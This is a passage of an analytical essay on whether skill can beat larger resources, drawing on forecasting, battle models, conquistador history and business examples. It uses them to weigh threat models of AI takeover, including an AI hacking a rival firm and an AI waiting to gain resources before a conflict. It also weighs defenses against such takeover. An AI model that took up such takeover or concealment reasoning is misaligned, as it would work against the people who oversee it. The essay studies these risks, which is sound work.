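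The ceiling gets lower as forecasts reach further ahead. Suppose a candidate leads by four points, and the lead drifts at random with a standard deviation that is one point after a week and grows with the square root of time.

| Weeks until the vote | Best possible forecast | Expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 64 | 69% | 0.21 |

At 64 weeks, a perfect forecaster does only slightly better than someone who always says 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the questions resolved so far have the shortest horizons, so the benchmark gives little evidence about plans that take years.

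### Chaos, and why control can need less foresight

In some systems, uncertainty grows much faster than this. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that a task can leave little room to outperform people for two reasons. It can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even unlimited intelligence couldn't do it well. They use chaos theory to show that some predictions are hard in this way.

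In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error of a tenth of a millimeter would, in principle, exceed a meter and a half after six hits. Measuring the ball's starting position a hundred times more precisely extends the forecast by fewer than three hits. Weather forecasts fail in a similar way. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of these forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better.

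Some predictions about chaotic systems are still possible. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year may know how often it rains in that month. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some human behavior unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over a long period. They don't claim to have proven this, since chaos in single neurons needn't affect what a whole person does.

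A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a LessWrong post, replied that the more an intelligent agent can control an outcome, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter and correct its path after every hit. The error then grows to only half a millimeter before the next correction, however long the game lasts, so the player never needs to predict more than one hit ahead.

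A player can steer a chaotic system only while they can keep intervening. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* noted that such a system stops following the plan once the controller loses contact with it. A skilled agent that starts with few resources may have few ways to make corrections, so it would have to rely more on long-range prediction, where skill helps least.

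Control also requires conditional forecasts, because an agent choosing between two actions needs to know what would happen after each. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

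## War: when skill has made up for numbers

In war, one side usually has more soldiers than the other, and historians can try to count this handicap. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out how much better a smaller force has to be to make up the difference, and that this depends on the kind of fighting.

### Lanchester's laws

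Suppose Anna commands A soldiers and Ben commands B. Each of Anna's soldiers puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each of Ben's puts *b* out of action. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, the two forces shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The quantity aA² − bB² then stays the same during the battle, because both terms fall at the rate 2abAB. If it starts positive, Ben runs out of soldiers first. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers, and an army outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality. This *square law* is meant for aimed fire at a distance, where a larger force fires more shots and each of its soldiers takes a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

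The *linear law* is meant for hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can face only one enemy at a time and the rest have to wait. Strength is then quality times numbers, so a force outnumbered three to one needs three times the quality to match its enemy. The same law applies to unaimed fire into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more targets to hit. Some modern analysts compromise between the linear and square laws by raising numbers to the power of 1.5.

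| Outnumbered by | Quality needed, linear law | With an exponent of 1.5 | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

A good commander can reduce these requirements. If Anna has 1,000 soldiers and catches Ben's 3,000 in three separate groups of 1,000, her soldiers need to be only three times as good as his under the square law. Choosing who fights whom can help her as much as making her soldiers much better shots.

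Both laws leave out luck, so the stronger force always wins, however small its advantage. They give how much higher in quality a smaller force must be to match a larger one, but not the equivalent difference in rating points.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Early tests were encouraging. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes Engel's study of the battle of Iwo Jima, which matched American casualties reasonably well. A study of Korean War battles predicted casualties to within 1% to 13%, but only when the simulated units had to use the same tactics as the real ones.

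Later tests were mostly disappointing. The institute, which studies combat statistics, also lists nine tests on its own data (2016), none of which established the square law or, really, the linear one. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted Germany's last great offensive in the west. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that several versions of the equations fitted about equally well, and none particularly well.

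Hartley and Helmbold (1995) examined data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea. The data didn't fit a single square-law battle but did fit a series of three, with a new one starting every six or seven days. A model with constant daily casualties fitted just as well.

One problem with the laws is that many soldiers in a large battle aren't fighting at any given moment. Counting only the troops in contact improves the fit at Kursk considerably, and the linear law then fits best. Armies also tend to give up long before they run out of soldiers. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of the American Civil War, estimates the chance of winning from each side's ability to keep fighting after losing a given share of its force. The laws are useful for reasoning about numbers and quality, but the exact exponent isn't reliable.

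### Dupuy's estimates of fighting quality

In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), the American military historian Trevor Dupuy tries to measure fighting quality directly. He starts with each side's theoretical combat power, based on its numbers, weapons and circumstances. He then scores the actual result by casualties, ground gained and whether each side achieved its mission. Relative combat effectiveness is the two sides' actual power ratio divided by their theoretical one.

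At Antietam in 1862, Robert E. Lee's 39,000 Confederates held off George McClellan's 89,000 Union troops. After allowing for the advantages of defense, Dupuy's model gave Lee's army 0.71 times the power of McClellan's. The battle's outcome implied a ratio of 1.16, so Lee's army fought 1.63 times as effectively as the model predicted.

| Fighting | More effective side | Dupuy's estimate |
|---|---|---|
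| Antietam, 1862 | Lee's army against McClellan's | 1.63 |
| A panzer corps at Kursk, 1943 | Germans against Soviets | 2.4 |
| Italy and northwest Europe, 1943–45 | Germans against Western Allies | about 1.2 |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | British against Argentines | 2.5 to 4 |

The Falklands figure is a guess, because Dupuy had not analyzed that war in detail. About 6,400 British troops landed against some 13,000 Argentines, who surrendered 27 days later. Germany had higher scores than the Soviets and the Western Allies but lost to both, which Dupuy attributes to their greater numbers.

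The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) describes a 1985 *Washington Post* article that quotes Dupuy as saying German soldiers inflicted casualties at a rate about 50% higher than British and American troops did, whether attacking or defending. His rule of thumb is that the casualty ratio is about the square of relative effectiveness, so a relative effectiveness of 1.2 gives a casualty ratio of about 1.44. The square law predicts the same relationship, but this is weak support for it because Dupuy calculates effectiveness partly from casualties.

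The German figures depend heavily on how large an advantage the defender is assumed to have. In Dupuy's sample, the Americans were attacking in 36 of the 39 engagements between American and German divisions. He multiplies a defender's strength by 1.6 for a fortified defense, while operations researchers have used 3.8. With the researchers' values for defense, German infantry divisions drop from 1.25 times as effective as American ones to 0.89 times. German tank divisions still come out ahead, but they fought in a third of the engagements and were only about 15% of the German army's tank and infantry divisions.

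A deeper problem is that Dupuy's measure is whatever the model fails to explain, so it includes luck, surprise, supply and any error in the value given to a weapon, as well as training and leadership. For Antietam, he assumes the troops were equally good and credits the whole difference to the generals, rating Lee 10 and McClellan 6. One reader of the article objected that generals can be good or bad in far too many ways to be rated with a single number.

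### The Gulf War of 1991

Technology makes the effect of troop quality even harder to isolate. In 1991, a US-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and lost only 240 of them. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defense analyst Stephen Biddle points out that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. He argues that neither better weapons nor better soldiers can explain it alone, and that new weapons let skilled troops punish an enemy's mistakes far more severely than before.

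His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, where a smaller American force attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles and destroyed one. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles showed the Americans where the tanks were but did not stop shells. Their forward observers also failed to warn them of the attack.

Analysts recreated the battle in a computer simulation and varied the conditions. The American force had 68 armored vehicles.

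| American conditions | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Both | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | 40 |
| Attackers arrive strung out | Both | more than 25 |

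In the simulation, when the Americans had all their technology, they lost almost nothing if the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes, and most of their vehicles if the Iraqis made neither. The advantage of being more skilled therefore depends on the weapons, and an army can't have one fixed rating for skill. Because a simulation contains its designers' assumptions about combat, Biddle uses it alongside the historical record.

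Other analysts disagree with Biddle. According to his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Daryl Press thinks that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. Press's example for skill is a battle at Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replies that the Marines were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions, and that he is explaining the tiny losses, not the victory. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, criticizes American analysts for ignoring the enemy, and Biddle counts him among those who think the Iraqis hardly fought.

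The Gulf War can't show how large a handicap skill can overcome, because the more skilled side also had better weapons and more troops. Exercises at the US Army's National Training Center provide better evidence. In hundreds of mock battles there, visiting units with modern M1A1 tanks have faced a resident force that simulates older Soviet T-72s. Biddle reports that the resident force almost always wins. Part of its skill comes from extensive practice on that ground, which wouldn't help it elsewhere.

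### Wars won by the weaker side

Over a whole war, a weaker side has more ways to win. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) counted about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won 28.5% of them.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
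| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

By the Elo formula, a 28.5% win rate corresponds to a disadvantage of about 160 points, less than one 75% step. That seems far too little for a fivefold disadvantage. The gap was about 350 points in the first period and had disappeared by the last.

Part of the explanation is how Ivan Arreguín-Toft measures power. He multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the result for the stronger side because it often has commitments elsewhere. A country with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its troops would therefore qualify. The measure also leaves out technology and foreign help, although the United States and the Soviet Union supported many weaker sides during the Cold War. Weak states that expect to lose may also give in without a fight, so they aren't counted.

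Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the stronger side tends to win when both sides use similar strategies, and the weaker side tends to win when they use opposite ones, as when guerrillas avoid an army seeking a decisive battle. He thinks this holds whatever the type of government or weapons. If so, many of these upsets resemble one chess style countering another more than a better player beating a worse one. The two sides may also have different goals. The United States lost in Vietnam even though, by Dupuy's account, it arguably won all the battles.

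### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The most extreme upsets in this debate are the Spanish conquests in the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally conquer a large part of the world. He was writing about AI, but his argument depends on the history.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztecs could eventually field at least 80,000 warriors, or 160 for each of his men. To match them, his men would have needed to be 160 times as effective under the linear law and more than 25,000 times as effective under the square law, which are larger advantages than weapons or tactics could have given them.

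Cortés won by improving his odds. He took the emperor hostage, and after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, he allied with the city of Tlaxcala and other enemies of Aztec rule. For the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so he may no longer have been outnumbered.

Smallpox also killed people on all sides, so it can help explain the final victory, but by Kokotajlo's account it arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor. In Peru, by contrast, a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Inca empire when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its ruler.

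Historians still dispute how much of the result to credit to disease. Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, among others, give it a central role. Critics of Kokotajlo add that an epidemic can destroy an army's chain of command as well as reduce its size. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three history books.

His best reply is the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Plague played no part. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. But he was capturing ports, not whole empires, and Portugal had excellent ships, so his success is less surprising than the other two.

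The importance of technology is also uncertain. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spanish had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Others consider the military gap enormous, especially because Inca armies had never fought cavalry.

A battle in 1520 avoids most of these problems. A Spanish force about twice the size of Cortés's own had landed to arrest him. He left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack with the rest, and recruited the survivors. Both sides were Spanish, so neither better weapons nor immunity to smallpox can explain the result. The upset was also much smaller than the conquest of an empire.

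Kokotajlo denies that he chose only convenient examples. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others, and found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching. So the first two weren't unique. But anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find them, and expeditions that failed early are less likely to be famous. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who looked at battles in general, thought that even the most talented general of his day would struggle to beat an army twice the size of his own.

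### Could commanders form a skill chain?

A skill chain requires many contests under similar conditions. Generals seldom fight the same opponent more than a few times, and each battle has different troops, ground and weather. A defeated general may also lose his command before a rematch.

Ethan Arsht tried to get around this with a statistic from baseball, "wins above replacement". According to We Are The Mighty, a military website, he used Wikipedia data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals. He modeled the chance that an average general with the same numbers would have won, and credited the real general with the difference. At Borodino in 1812, where the French slightly outnumbered the Russians, that chance was 51%, so Napoleon earned 0.49 wins.

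Napoleon came first with a total of 16.7, more than twice Julius Caesar's 7.4. He won 38 of his 43 battles, while an average general would have been expected to win about half of them. That record puts him about 350 rating points above an average general, or nearly two 75% steps. With so few battles, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 200 to 500 points. Napoleon was probably also lucky, since he came first on a list of thousands.

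The ranking has other serious flaws. Totals favor generals with long careers, and the data include only nine battles for Alexander the Great. The model adjusts for army size but attributes everything else to the general, including the effect of well-trained troops. It also penalizes good strategy, because a general who arranges to outnumber the enemy earns less for winning. Dupuy's ratings are no more stable, since he scores Lee at 10 for Antietam and Chancellorsville but 8 for Gettysburg, which Lee lost.

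Even with perfect data, it would take about 30 battles to show reliably that a general who wins 75% of the time is better than average, and about 200 for one who wins 60%. Since each battle has at least two commanders, Arsht's generals may average little more than one battle each.

A training center could do better, because it can repeat a battle with the same forces on the same ground and change only the commander. With enough repetitions, it could build a real skill chain and measure how many extra tanks each step is worth. But it would test only how well commanders use the forces they are given, and Cortés owed much of his success to the allies he recruited.

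## Is strategic competition as a whole deep or shallow?

Firms, governments and political movements compete for money and influence, but nobody can make them play each other thousands of times to build a skill chain. Any estimate of how deep this competition is therefore has to be argued from its features. Some people think a player smarter than the best people and organizations would gain little from being smarter, while others think such a player would win from almost any starting position.

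### Why extra skill might add little

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans. Their main premise is that detailed models beat simple rules of thumb over short periods, but noise shrinks this advantage as the forecast gets longer.

Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if long-term decisions strongly rewarded the ability these tests measure, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, or about 3 standard deviations above average.

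This is weak evidence about AI. Boards and voters choose leaders for many other reasons, and the scores of chief executives rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. The data also cover only differences among people, so they don't measure the headroom above the best of them.

Slow feedback is a separate premise. An AI system that learns by trial and error needs to find out which attempts succeeded. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step plan reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan do. A chess program can return to the position where it went wrong and try another move, but a company can't relaunch last year's product. Barak and Edelman wrote before this kind of training became standard for AI agents, so they probably underestimated how much it could achieve.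 Their point about contests that last for years still holds, because nobody can rerun those contests.

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI), the journalist Timothy B. Lee adds that much useful knowledge comes only from experiments. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee also thinks companies and armies keep much of what they know private and would not share it with a hostile AI.

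Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, put more weight on limits outside the AI system, which it can't remove by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, because institutions change slowly. But such limits constrain building a business more than attacking one. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt a technology.

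In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace describes several kinds of task with little headroom. These include very easy tasks like tic-tac-toe, intractable ones like long-range weather forecasting, and tasks where people already get most of the available value. For example, even a brilliant designer could hardly improve the fork. Grace presents this as a gap in the argument for AI takeover, but she guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall and does not conclude that competition is shallow.

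Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. So far AI has only matched the best forecasters, but it has raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Donating isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so neither prediction has clearly failed, but the second looks shakier.

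All these writers also rely on an ambitious AI facing able opponents, since it would compete against people who have AI tools of their own. Chess suggests that this protection may be only temporary. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but the person now seems to contribute nothing. A reader of Grace's essay argued similarly about work in general that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will beat a person with an AI.

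Barak and Edelman's best reply is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people could keep control by asking AI advisers for plans they can verify. That works if good plans have short explanations, but not if the best plan is like a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of possible replies.

### Why extra skill might add a lot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a conflict with superhuman AI to a game against Stockfish, in which anyone can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. On its own, this comparison only assumes that the conflict resembles a chess game with equal pieces, and titotal's games against a queenless Stockfish show how much that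 assumption matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without relying on chess, that a player who understands the world better can make moves the other side doesn't know exist. Aztec soldiers who saw a Spanish ship arrive had no way to foresee guns. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagined sending the plans for an air conditioner back several centuries. People could have read the whole design without realizing it would produce cold air, because they didn't know the physics. By contrast, someone who starts a chess game with an extra queen knows every move the engine is allowed to make.

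This is a good reason to expect more depth than in any board game, but new moves can require a lot of labor and equipment. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, and Grace doubts that a somewhat superhuman mind could replace a workforce of that size. Many copies of an AI might, but they would need computers, laboratories and factories. An AI that starts without resources can therefore make some new moves much more easily than others. Finding a flaw in software takes little equipment, while building a new weapon may take a lot.

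The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a smarter designer would need fewer experiments, because it could choose designs that work even if some measurements are wrong. Engineers already do this when they build in safety margins. Such designs reduce the disadvantage of slow feedback, though it is hard to say by how much.

Others point to the number of possible moves. A reader of Understanding AI replied that chess already offers about 35 moves a turn, too many for a program to examine every continuation. Programs handled this by learning which moves to ignore. The same approach let the program AlphaStar beat almost all human players at StarCraft, a video game with hidden information and far more possible actions than chess.

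The number of possible moves doesn't measure a game's depth. A lottery with a million tickets offers a million moves and requires no skill. One reader of titotal's chess experiment argued that in the real world, a good action usually has many similar actions that work almost as well. If so, finding the best one may be worth little.

A large distance from perfect play leaves room for a much better player, but it doesn't make small advantages decisive. In Go, beginners are the furthest from perfect play, yet a 30-kyu player who is one rank stronger than the opponent wins only slightly more than half the time. A one-rank advantage matters far more among strong players, who are much closer to perfect play. This suggests that another reader was wrong to assert that life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive.

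The claim that people are far from the best possible play has better support. Scott Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that evolution did not select people for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, so there is little reason to expect that they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes training, data and tools. Both could be right, since an unaided person may be far from the limit even if a well-equipped team is close to it.

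Slow feedback is another reason to think strategic competition is deep. Go professionals play thousands of games, each with a clear result, and the best still seem to be two or three stones short of perfect play. Chief executives and presidents make far fewer comparable decisions and seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so they are probably further from the best possible strategy than Go champions are. The same lack of feedback would limit an AI, unless it could learn from simulations or from the records of many organizations at once.

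Noise is less of a problem for a player who can steer events, like a pinball player who corrects the ball's path after every hit. Preparation also helps. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that people prepare for whatever weather comes as well as forecasting it. But preparation costs money, so it works better for a player who already has resources.

### Two firms over ten years

Four questions from the games help test both cases. How much of the result is luck? How many decisions come before the result becomes final? Does the handicap fade or persist? Can the less skilled side simplify the contest?

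Barak and Edelman suggest comparing two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every role. Suppose the human-led firm starts out worth $90 million and the AI-led firm $10 million, and whichever is worth more after ten years wins.

A simple model can show how much better the AI-led firm would have to be. Let d be its advantage in average yearly growth, and let σ be the standard deviation of each firm's growth from year to year. If growth compounds continuously and the two firms' luck is independent,

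chance that the AI-led firm is ahead = Φ((10d − ln 9) / (σ√20)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap to close is ln 9, because one firm starts nine times as large as the other.

| Yearly growth advantage of the AI-led firm | Chance of winning if σ is 10% | Chance of winning if σ is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 points | 0.4% | 19% |
| 20 points | 33% | 44% |
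| 30 points | 96% | 73% |

The AI-led firm needs to grow about 22 percentage points faster every year to have an even chance of winning. Luck doesn't change that figure, just as a coin toss before a chess game doesn't change the handicap that makes two players even. But luck greatly affects the odds above and below the break-even point. In an unpredictable industry, the AI-led firm has a reasonable chance of winning with a modest advantage, and a 27% chance of losing even with an enormous one.

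The number of decisions to count depends on which ones the two firms make differently. Suppose each firm makes two major strategic choices a year for ten years, and the AI chief executive chooses better 55% of the time. The AI-led firm would then have about a 59% chance of making the better choice more often than its rival, and a 16% chance of tying. With the same edge in 2,000 smaller decisions, it would almost always come out ahead. Barak and Edelman would answer that the human-led firm's AI engineers handle the smaller decisions equally well, so the firms differ only in the 20 large ones.

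This is the most important disagreement in the example. Grace lists some reasons why an AI that pursues a goal on its own might beat a person using the same AI as a tool. Every part of its work can take the final goal into account, and it loses no time passing information between person and machine. She thinks the time saved matters most for quick, unimportant tasks and least for large decisions, where a short delay is harmless. If she is right, the AI-led firm would do better in high-speed trading than in shipbuilding.

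The growth advantage the AI-led firm needs also depends on how long the contest lasts and whether the larger firm's lead fades or helps it grow. If the extra $80 million is only a head start, the advantage needed for an even chance falls from 22 points to 11 when the contest lasts 20 years instead of ten. If patents make up two thirds of the larger firm's value and expire within the decade, the gap shrinks to three to one, and 11 points a year is enough even over ten years. But size may also bring cheaper loans and better terms from suppliers. If these add five points a year to the larger firm's growth, the AI-led firm needs an advantage of about 27 points over ten years.

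The larger firm can also simplify the game. It can copy its rival's products, sign customers to long contracts, cut prices until the smaller firm runs out of cash, or buy the smaller firm outright. The AI-led firm can complicate the game by moving into a new market where cash and existing customers are less useful, but it may have trouble finding investors for a strategy it can't explain. Barak and Edelman doubt that experienced boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive, so distrust would be a further handicap.

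On these assumptions, the contest is fairly shallow, because it involves a lot of luck, few decisions separate the firms, and the richer side can simplify. But the human chief executive may not keep making the major decisions. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most or all big decisions to AI. The two firms would then be about equally skilled, and the smaller firm's chance of winning would be at most 5% in the table. A victory for the larger firm would not show that people still controlled either one.

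Two firms can be in a shallow contest over market share and a deep one over computer security. An AI trying to break into its larger rival's computers can make thousands of attempts, learn from each within seconds, and lose little when one fails. A single success might erase the rival's advantage. The defender can still simplify the contest, for example by disconnecting important machines or using software with mathematically proven security.

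### Why the real world may have no single depth

Elo ratings work in chess because players keep meeting under the same rules, but in strategic competition the players can choose which contest to enter. A firm that is bad at research can compete on price, and a country with a weak army can compete through trade. An average over all possible contests would therefore mean little. One reader objected to Barak and Edelman on these grounds, arguing that an AI needs only one kind of long-term strategy in which it has a large advantage. But the AI would gain lasting power that way only if it could use its winnings in other contests.

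Coalitions make it even harder to rank the players. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, and decisions need a majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest shareholder has as much voting power as the others. A skilled player with few resources may do very well in such a position, as Cortés did among the enemies of the Aztecs. But if a player looks too strong, the others may unite against them. Ratings from two-player games can't predict which will happen.

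In many contests, both sides can gain. If the AI-led firm grows from $10 million to $200 million while its rival grows from $90 million to $500 million, it loses by the rule above but has still done very well. Grace points out that both sides can also become more skilled without either gaining. If AI prosecutors and AI defense lawyers both become brilliant, trials may end much as they do now, even though either side would easily beat a human lawyer.

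The biggest difference from chess is that resources can buy skill. A player with an extra queen can't exchange it for a higher rating, but a firm with $90 million can hire the best people and pay for the best AI. In board games, the stronger side's effective advantage is the rating gap D minus the handicap H. This formula fails in business or war because a larger H can also reduce D. If the richer side can buy AI as good as its opponent's, it closes the skill gap and still has more resources.

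This could fail if the best AI is not for sale, or if the AI that the richer side buys does not serve it faithfully. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals, especially governments, can match the most advanced AI within months. The journalist Derek Thompson describes how, if AI learns to improve itself quickly, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Whether a lead in skill lasts for months or keeps growing may therefore matter more than how many levels of skill exist.

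### What each answer means for AI power

If strategic competition is shallow, an AI that starts without money, allies or legal rights is unlikely to take them from people who have them. Its power would depend mostly on what people give it. Limiting its access to money, weapons and important computer systems would be very effective, because it couldn't make up for lacking them with better plans.

A shallow world would still be dangerous in some ways. If resources usually beat skill, an AI system that already controlled factories, armies and most of the economy would be hard to remove, even if its human opponents had the better strategy. People would have to be careful about gradually handing authority to AI systems, since they might not be able to take it back.

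If strategic competition is deep and the best human organizations are far from the limit of skill, a more capable AI could recover from a much worse start. Keeping it short of money would help less, particularly if it could find contests with quick feedback and cheap attempts. Defenders would need trustworthy AI of similar ability and would have to keep any gap in ability from growing. They would also have reason to limit the number of such contests by building systems that are simple, separate and easy to check. Barak and Edelman recommend software with proven security, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to spread defenses across society so that no single failure is disastrous.

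Even in a deep contest, some positions are hopeless. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a superintelligent chess player who starts with only a king and pawns and would lose to an amateur with a full set of pieces. An AI in a similar position would do better to cooperate, or to wait until it had more resources, than to start a conflict. People therefore can't conclude that an AI would lose a conflict just because they see no sign of one.
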